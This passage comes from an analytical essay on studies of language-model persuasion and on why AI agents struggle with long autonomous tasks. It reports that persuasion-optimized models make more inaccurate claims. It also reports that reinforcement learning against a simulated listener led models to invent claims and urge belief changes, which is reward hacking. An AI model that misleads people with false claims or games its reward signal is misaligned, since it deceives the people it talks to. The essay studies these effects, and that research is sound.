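To isolate the contribution of pretraining, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same chat training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Each tenfold increase in the amount of computation used in pretraining added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect (confidence interval 1.42 to 2.25). The largest model used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, so the fitted line rises almost seven points between them.

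Larger pretraining runs therefore helped a good deal, as the explanation from training text predicts. But some of the rise probably reflects basic competence at conversation. The smallest model has only half a billion parameters, and 10.6% of the people assigned to it never gave a final rating, compared with 2.6% for the largest open model.

Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, although the two seem to differ only in post-training. By the study's estimate, a model trained with a hundred times the compute of the best models would be only 3.2 points more persuasive.

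### Learning from measured opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training on outcomes. In the first, they trained open models to imitate the persuader in 9,270 conversations, chosen because the participant's opinion had moved further than factors such as their starting opinion, age and politics would predict.

The second used a reward model, which scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be:

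1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations, each with ratings from before and after.
2. They cut every conversation off at successive turns and trained GPT-4o to predict the final effect from what had happened so far.
3. They also trained it to predict the participant's next reply, whether the participant would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra targets helped to stop it from merely memorising the examples.
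4. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the winner.

The training data therefore included the same people's replies, expressed reactions and changed beliefs, which web text hardly ever provides together. The next table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

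| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute, same chat training | 1.83 | varies |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.26 | 7.3 |
| Reward model picks replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model picks replies, companies' models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
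| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The reward model made the open models about a third more persuasive. Pretraining adds 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, so getting the same gain that way would take roughly 18 times the compute. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models had already learned most of what there is to learn about persuasion from pretraining text. For the companies' models, the gain was only about 6%. This could mean that they had already learned more, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest another reason: the 12 replies these models write may be very similar, which leaves the reward model little to choose from.

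Imitating successful conversations did not detectably increase persuasion (p = 0.23). One person's change of opinion is a noisy measure of how persuasive a conversation was, so many of the "successful" conversations were probably ordinary ones with someone who happened to be receptive. Imitation also leaves out the failures, as it did in *EnvLunch*, whereas the reward model was trained on them too.

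The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of the two open models it chose replies for. No condition had an ordinary GPT-4o pick from the same 12 replies, so the experiment can't show how much of the reward model's result came from training on the 56,283 conversations and how much came from abilities GPT-4o already had. GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4, could already forecast fairly well which messages would change survey answers.

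Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". In the study, Llama-3.1-8B did match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but only when a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose its replies.

### More facts, and more false ones

Each model received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The most effective was to rely on facts and evidence. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, worked better than both moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

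Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, at about 0.30 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among the companies' models. The correlation across the eight instructions was 0.77, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

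A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose:

- When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.
- That version's claims were also accurate 12.5 points less often than those of the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive.
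- The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points, while imitation, which didn't make them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Llama-3.1-405B had explicit permission to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Presumably a model that has to keep producing factual claims starts to run out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the best model, instruction and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, with 30% of the claims inaccurate.

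### A smaller trial with the opposite result

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in three stages and tested the texts it wrote after each one. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it on arguments from an earlier Anthropic study, without marking which ones had worked. In the last stage, the only one to use outcomes, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had moved its reader further.

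In the test, 835 Americans read texts about ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Their opinions shifted by 0.103 on the study's scale after texts from the first stage, 0.178 after the second and 0.185 after the third. Neutral texts shifted opinions by 0.056. Training on arguments therefore made the texts more persuasive, but adding measured outcomes made no detectable difference.

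The trial can't rule out a useful gain from training on outcomes, though. Given the spread of the results, the last stage could have changed the average shift by between about −0.05 and +0.06, compared with the 0.076 that the arguments had added. The last stage's pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the second stage, so they contained little new text. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones, which is strange, since a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people in the UK by 6.1 points out of 100. Something in the trial's set-up may have weakened the texts' effect. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance.

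The two experiments disagree about imitation as well as outcomes, and their starting models may explain the disagreement about imitation. Llama had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website when Dalmiere and colleagues gave it well-formed arguments, so it had a lot of room to improve, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a reasonable political conversation. On outcomes, Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence is much stronger because they had far more data and tested their models on far more people.

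### Persuading a simulated listener

Measuring real people's beliefs is slow and expensive, so some developers train persuasive models against another language model that simulates the listener. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards based on a simulated listener's beliefs during the conversation.

This kind of training can raise the score for the wrong reasons. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average shift in a stubborn simulated listener's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one small model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. After 100 training steps, a model invented more than six claims per game, up from about one. The models also started using sentences like "I urge you to update your belief". By Austin's distinction,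 that is urging, not persuading. It apparently worked on the simulated listener, but few people would change their minds because of it.

Language models are poor stand-ins for people whose beliefs are changing. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scored ordinary prompted models at 64 for resemblance to human listeners, compared with about 80 for a human reference. A simulator that keeps an explicit record of the listener's beliefs scored 81, so better practice partners are possible. But an ordinary simulated listener contains only what a language model has already learned about people, so success in persuading it can't show what pretraining text was missing.

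### Likes and replays

Records of engagement, such as likes and clicks, are much easier to collect than records of belief. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, began with 180 million tweets from company accounts. They looked for pairs that the same account had posted within 45 days of each other, with similar meanings but different numbers of likes, and found about 1.57 million. In one pair, "Pictures that will convince you about climate change" did better than a wordier version about "stunning timelapse photos". (The two tweets also had different pictures, so the wording may not deserve the credit.)

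Models trained mainly on text did little better than chance at picking the more successful tweet in a pair. Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, was right about half the time, and GPT-4o was right 62% of the time after seeing ten examples. After Singh and colleagues trained Vicuna on the tweets, it was right 81% of the time, or 77% for companies that weren't in the training data.

They also trained a model with the labels reversed, so that it learned to pick the less popular tweet. A model with no prior knowledge should learn the false rule as easily as the true one, and would then be right about 20% of the time on correctly labelled pairs. This model was right 38% of the time. Pretraining had apparently given it some information about what people like, even though it couldn't use that information when asked directly.

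Singh and colleagues then tested whether the training carried over to persuasion. They gave models a person's opinion and an argument that the person had read, and asked them to predict the person's opinion afterwards. The rank correlation with the real answers was 0.07 for untrained Vicuna, 0.47 for the version trained on likes alone and 0.51 for GPT-4o. The higher scores may not reflect much skill at predicting persuasion, because one argument seldom moves people far, and a model that repeated the person's first opinion would probably score well too.

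The trained model also rewrote unpopular tweets. Based on tournament ratings, its versions would beat GPT-4o's about 57% of the time. The judge was another model trained on the same likes, so no real audience compared the versions.

In an earlier experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on YouTube data to predict how often viewers replayed each scene of a video, on a scale where the most replayed scene scores 100. When the researchers hid the figures for the opening scenes, the model's predictions were within five points of the actual score 55.1% of the time, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4 given ten examples.

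Most of that advantage came from filling in missing replay figures when the rest of the video's figures were visible. When the figures were hidden for the whole video, no version of the trained model scored above 17.2%, and GPT-4 scored 14.3%. On a separate test of predicting likes as a share of likes and dislikes, GPT-3.5, which had no special training on audiences, had a much smaller error than the trained model.

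Even if a model predicts engagement well, engagement is not the same as persuasion. Viewers may replay a scene because the speaker mumbled. A tweet praising a charity's supporters may get thousands of likes without changing anyone's mind, while a dull one about a tax deadline may get three likes but prompt hundreds of people to file on time. These experiments show that models can learn a good deal about audiences from data that pretraining text mostly lacks, but not that this knowledge would help them change beliefs.

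### Ratings as reactions

Chatbots also learn from reactions that developers collect after pretraining. Usually, people compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model trained on their choices scores the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. Each comparison records how someone reacted to two messages in the same situation, which web pages rarely do.

A preference shows how someone reacted to a text, not whether it changed their beliefs. People may prefer an answer because it flatters or agrees with them. Even when they rate persuasiveness, they are judging how a text sounds. For *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), people compared 2,697 pairs of short texts and marked which used more persuasive language and by how much. A model can learn such judgements well without learning whether the texts persuaded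 anyone.

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both received this general kind of training before they matched or beat people in the persuasion trials, so their success can't be attributed to pretraining text alone. The 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o shows how much post-training can matter, but OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so it's unclear whether ratings caused the difference.

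Ratings can't be essential, though. Hackenburg and colleagues' open models had learned to chat from example conversations rather than ratings, and still shifted people's opinions by 7.3 points. Ratings may have influenced them indirectly. The researchers had to remove phrases such as "As an AI language model" from the examples, so a chatbot evidently wrote some of them, and raters probably had some influence on that chatbot's style.

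### Knowing readers or having arguments

Models might persuade because they have learned what changes people's minds, or because they can quickly produce relevant facts and fluent arguments. The first ability would have to come from recorded reactions of some kind. The second needs only text full of facts and arguments, whether or not anyone replied to them.

Much of the levers study favours the second account. Facts worked better than psychological techniques, and the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness. Information about the participant should help a persuader who understands people, but it added less than half a point. In the much smaller debate experiment of 2024, GPT-4 had seemed to owe most of its advantage to such information. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that a machine with access to so many facts might beat even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades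 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) reports that it did.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the two accounts more directly with a game. A listener has to choose one of three proposals but doesn't know all their effects. The persuader knows all the effects and wants the listener to choose a particular proposal. Two well-chosen facts will persuade the listener to choose it, but a listener who hears all the facts will choose a different one. In the hard version of the game, the persuader has to ask what the listener knows and wants.

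When the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's model o3 won the hard version 6% of the time, no better than chance, while human persuaders won 29%. o3 revealed about twice as many facts as the humans and asked fewer questions. But when people played the listener, o3 won 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. So o3 did well with people despite failing the test that required working out what a listener was thinking.

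In the hard version with human listeners, each kind of persuader played fewer than 50 games, and Moore and colleagues report that o3's lead was statistically significant only when persuaders could see what the listener knew and wanted. People may also have volunteered information that the program did not. When o3 could see the program's knowledge and preferences, it won 65% of games against it, compared with 22% for people, so it can use such information very well but was weak at getting it.

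The reward model provides the best evidence for the first account. It led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that explains about 0.35 of the 2.32 points they gained, or 15%. The rest must come from something other than the number of claims, such as choosing facts that matter more to the listener or raising them at a better moment. GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments and the test with reversed labels also suggest that models learn something from pretraining about what people generally respond to, even if they are poor at finding out what a particular person thinks.

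The two accounts overlap, because picking a relevant fact requires some idea of what the listener cares about. But if persuasiveness comes mostly from the supply of arguments, models can become persuasive without a dense record of persuasion. The third step of the argument, that skill at producing an effect follows the density of records of that effect, would then be wrong about persuasion, the ability it was supposed to explain. An experiment could separate the accounts by holding the facts constant. A model would present the same ten true claims to every listener, and a reward model trained on measured opinions would choose only their order and wording. If those choices changed more minds than random ones did, the reward model would have learned something about people that a larger supply of facts can't explain.

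## What else could explain the gap between persuasion and autonomous work?

A long job gives an agent far more chances to fail than a short conversation gives a persuader, which could explain much of the gap even if text recorded the effects of words and actions equally well. Three other explanations also don't depend on what text records: developers can train models most effectively on work that a computer can check, persuasion requires only text, and people may be easy to persuade about things they have barely considered.

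### Errors that accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then finishes a task of *t* steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Errors do less damage in conversations than in autonomous work. About 19% of the factual claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations were inaccurate, but the models still changed people's opinions. An agent that got 19% of its steps wrong and couldn't recover would finish a ten-step task only about 12% of the time.

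Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the tasks it can finish half the time ten times longer, so METR's time horizons could have grown very quickly without any sudden change in models' knowledge.

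Sinha and colleagues also tested whether length alone can make a model fail. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list, so gaps in the model's training text can't explain its mistakes. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without a mistake.

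The models also became less accurate as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the history, later answers got worse, even in larger models. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. When the model had to add many numbers in one turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the simple formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 additions.

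On more realistic work, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one day would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 10,664 runs on other tasks. A constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success held up until the task reached some critical length and then collapsed.

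### When agents recover

The formula $p^t$ is too pessimistic because it assumes that every error is fatal. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made on desktop and web tasks, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. One agent, for example, typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake and reopened the airline's site. Agents recovered from 55% of errors on the desktop tasks and 33% on the web tasks, though the web records had no screenshots, which may have hidden some recoveries.

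If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and recovers from 52% of its errors, it finishes a 100-step task 62% of the time, compared with 37% if it never recovers. If it recovers from 90% of its errors, it finishes 90% of the time. Getting modestly better at noticing mistakes can therefore raise the completion rate as much as making far fewer of them.

METR's data don't show how the risk of failure changes during a task. A constant failure rate implies that an agent's horizon at 80% success should be 32% of its horizon at 50%, but GPT-5's was 18%. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton and concluded that the failure rate probably falls as an agent gets further into a task.

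Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the risk of failure can seem to fall with time even when it is constant within every task. In a hypothetical case where half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a 10% risk, agents complete about 63% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of twenty-minute tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk and agents completed 63% of ten-minute tasks, they would complete only 39% of twenty-minute tasks.

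Zhao then tested the same problems at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking two open reasoning models for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of this drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt. Long tasks may therefore be harder from the start, as well as giving an agent more chances to fail.

Developers can also build systems that stop errors accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The system treated every move as a separate small problem, which few office jobs would allow, and took votes among repeated answers. If three answers are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.97% of the time, which raises success on 100 steps from 37% to 97%.

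Accumulating errors explain why long tasks are hard, but not why some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. To explain that, we need to know why agents make more errors, or recover from fewer, on some kinds of work.

### Work that a computer can check

One candidate is how easily a computer can check the result. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to score a model's attempts. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists five helpful conditions:

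- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking takes seconds
- many solutions can be checked at once
- the score closely tracks quality
- the score can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them

Software with good tests meets most of these conditions, while a plan to reorganise a hospital ward meets almost none, because its results may take a year to appear and staff may still disagree about them. The essay also attributes the slower progress of AI in the physical world to slow iteration, but offers no data on robots.

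In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on just 1,700 coding tasks built by experts raised Kimi K2.7 Code's scores on six outside benchmarks by between 4.7 and 20.0 percentage points. On SWE-Marathon, which involves building software for hours, the model went from completing one task in 20 to five in 20. All six benchmarks test coding, however, so the gains don't show that practice on checkable work makes an agent better at other work. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

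Easy checking also helps after training. In a 2026 post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, ryan_greenblatt points out that an agent can write tests, run them and keep fixing whatever fails. A bad decision then usually delays the job instead of ruining it. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Greenblatt estimates a 50% time horizon about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Models' taste and judgment seemed to be improving substantially more slowly.

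A commenter on the post gives another reason for the long horizons. Many of these projects consist of small fixes that a large team could make without understanding the whole program. An agent that spends a simulated year on one may be completing hundreds of short tasks, each with its own test.

Some evidence also suggests that ease of checking may explain only part of the gap. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* had GPT-5.4 rate METR's tasks on about 25 properties, including how easily an agent could check its work and how close the task was to typical training data. Neither of these clearly predicted which tasks four recent models did better on than the human completion times would suggest. But nearly all of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, so they differ little in how easily work can be checked, which makes any effect of checking hard to detect. An earlier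 analysis, described in a review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that agents improved on messy tasks at about the same rate as on neat ones.

Developers can also train models without a strict checker. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained small models on single answers and found that ordinary chat prompts scored by a reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics problems checked by a program. Open-ended answers improved only with a reward model. These results may not apply to long jobs, where a reward model would have to judge hundreds of decisions.

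The bigger problem with this explanation is that models matched people at persuasion early. A computer can't directly check whether someone's belief has changed, so if progress depended on automatic checking, persuasion should have come late. Checking can still explain why models improved so quickly at tidy software jobs and remain weaker at untidy ones.

### What an agent needs besides text

In a written debate, the conversation contains everything a model needs to persuade someone, and the model only has to produce text. An agent may also need to read a screen, operate tools and remember what it tried three hours ago. A capable model can therefore fail because the surrounding software doesn't give it what it needs.

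ARC-AGI-3 is a set of newly invented games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. When the software also preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, its best score was 99.9%. At low reasoning effort, the same change raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%. The model's training was the same in both conditions, so a shortage of records can't explain the difference.

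Sinha and colleagues found something similar with a simpler kind of working space, written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably chain even a few steps in one turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, could execute more than 100.

This explanation has become weaker as developers have fixed the problems it describes. Commercial agents in late 2026 had memory, tools and some ability to read screens, but the best still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Persuasion trials also suit chatbots because everything is in writing, whereas a human canvasser normally hears the hesitation in a voter's voice and notices the poster in the window.

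### People with few settled opinions

Perhaps models succeed at persuasion because the opinions they target are easy to change. If someone's opinion is roughly an average of the considerations they have come across, a few new ones will change it far more on an unfamiliar subject. Suppose two people rate a policy at 50 out of 100, one after hearing 5 considerations and the other after hearing 95. A chatbot then gives each of them 5 more that all point to a rating of 80. The first person's rating rises to 65, and the second person's only to 51.5.

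The supporting evidence is mostly indirect. Even untrained human persuaders had some success in the quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, where many questions were about trivia or forecasts that people had little reason to hold firm views on. The link Hackenburg and colleagues found between factual claims and persuasion also makes sense if listeners hadn't heard most of those claims before.

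But people who believe in a conspiracy theory have often thought hard about it, and GPT-4 durably weakened such beliefs. Human persuaders also benefit when people change their minds easily, so this account can't explain why a model would do better than a person. It could still explain why persuasion came first. If minds are easy to change, a fairly crude persuader can match an ordinary person long before a crude agent can match a programmer. A direct test would measure how much participants already knew about an issue, then compare how much the same model changed the views of those who knew a lot and those who knew little.

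### Games nobody had recorded

We can't judge from software whether records or checking matters more, because software has plenty of both. Tasks that are easy to check but hardly appear in text, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, are better evidence. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the games leave out the cultural knowledge models usually rely on, and that some are hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

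The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. We would expect roughly that result if text contained too few records of the effects of actions, but we would not expect GPT-6 Astra's later score of 99.9%. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them.

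The model's success doesn't prove that checking was responsible. OpenAI could have trained the model on the public games or on thousands of similar ones, which would have supplied automatic scores and new records of what actions did. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. But the model's success does show that a model can become competent at a task without people having written about it.

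### Languages hardly anyone uses

Obscure programming languages provide a second test. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five deliberately strange ones, such as Brainfuck, whose programs are written with only eight different symbols. A computer can check the answers equally well in every language, but GitHub has about 685,000 repositories tagged as Python and only 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck. The best models solved every problem in Python but at most 11% in any of the strange languages.

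These languages are also difficult by design, so the results may be weaker evidence for the importance of records than they appear. In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave agents a workspace where they could edit files and run programs as often as they liked. The table compares GPT-5.4, given up to five rounds of feedback, with two agents that had the full workspace.

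| Language | Tagged repositories | GPT-5.4, limited feedback | GPT-5.4, full workspace | Claude Sonnet 4.6, full workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 15.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70.0% |

The workspace made a very large difference to GPT-5.4, which supports both the checking and the format explanations. Scarcity didn't determine difficulty among these four languages, since Sonnet did worst in Brainfuck, which is by far the best recorded.

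The agents succeeded partly by avoiding writing directly in the unfamiliar languages. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, then tested and repaired those programs. When Sharma and colleagues made GPT-5.4 write Brainfuck directly, it solved 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79. Generating the code from JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as from Python. So an agent can do a kind of work that has few records if it can turn that work into a well-recorded kind.

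Written advice on how to do this barely helped weaker agents. But giving Sonnet a small library of working helper code raised its Brainfuck score from 12 problems to 64.

### Philosophy, case notes and management

Philosophy's literature contains centuries of arguments and replies, but no program can reliably grade them. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's recent tests, which suggests that abundant text isn't enough to make models good at a task when the results are hard to check. Persuasion is evidence against this, because it is also well recorded and hard to check, yet models are good at it. Part of the difference may be that judging an argument well can require expertise that persuading a stranger does not.

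The public record of casework and management is poorer than it looks. Doctors and social workers keep most case notes confidential, and the cases they publish tend to be unusual. Managers write a great deal about their decisions, but can't report what would have happened if they had decided otherwise. Negotiation has a similar problem, because a computer can easily check the final price but not whether the other side would have accepted less.

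Professional work that can be checked at the end offers a useful comparison. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with verifiable outcomes. The best agent passed 45.9% of them, with an average score of 77.4%. If that score gives credit for partly finished work, as it seems to, the agent did most of the work correctly but still failed more than half of the tasks. This fits quite well with the idea that errors accumulate. It also suggests that being able to check a task is of limited use until developers have built enough similar tasks to train on.

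### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the main predictions. "Strong" means about as good as people or better. Researchers have tested the predictions marked "held", "mixed" or "failed" at least roughly, and the unmarked ones still lack a good test.

| Explanation | Terminal work | Desktop control | New games | Robots | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce records | Better than desktop: mixed | Worse than terminal: mixed | Weak: failed | Weak | Strong: held |
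| Accumulating errors | Worse on long tasks: held | Worse on long tasks | Worse in long games | Worse on long tasks | Strong in short chats: held |
| Automatic checking | Strong on tested code: held | Strong if a program can score it | Strong: held | Weak, because trials are slow | Weak: failed |
| Format and tools | Better than desktop | Weak without good vision | Weak without memory: held | Weak without touch and motor control | Strong in writing: held |
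| Easy human targets | None | None | None | None | Strongest on unfamiliar issues |

The "mixed" results for scarce records come from AgentWorldBench, which tests prediction rather than performance. Robots are of limited use for choosing between the explanations. They combine poor records, slow trials and difficult perception, so three of the explanations predict that they will perform poorly.

### How the explanations can combine

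Scarce records could raise an agent's error rate at each step, which would reduce its chance of success much more in a week of work than in a brief exchange. Suppose an agent gets 0.2% of steps wrong on well-recorded work and 2% wrong on poorly recorded work. On a five-step task, it would succeed 99% of the time with good records and 90% with poor ones. On a 100-step task, the rates would be 82% and 13%.

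Checking can make up for the missing records. If the agent on poorly recorded work can test its results and recover from nine errors in ten, its rate of fatal errors falls to 0.2% per step, and it again finishes the 100-step task 82% of the time. Memory and tools also help by making errors rarer or easier to notice. Agents should then do worst on long jobs that are both poorly recorded and hard to check, such as a good deal of office work.

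Researchers could test this with a version of Python in which every keyword and library function had a new name. People would find it about as easy to learn as ordinary Python, so it would avoid the main weakness of the strange languages. Agents would do short and long tasks in both versions, with and without being able to run their code. If scarce records raise the error rate per step, ordinary Python's lead should grow as tasks get longer and shrink when agents can run their code. If records don't matter, agents should do equally well in both versions at every task length.
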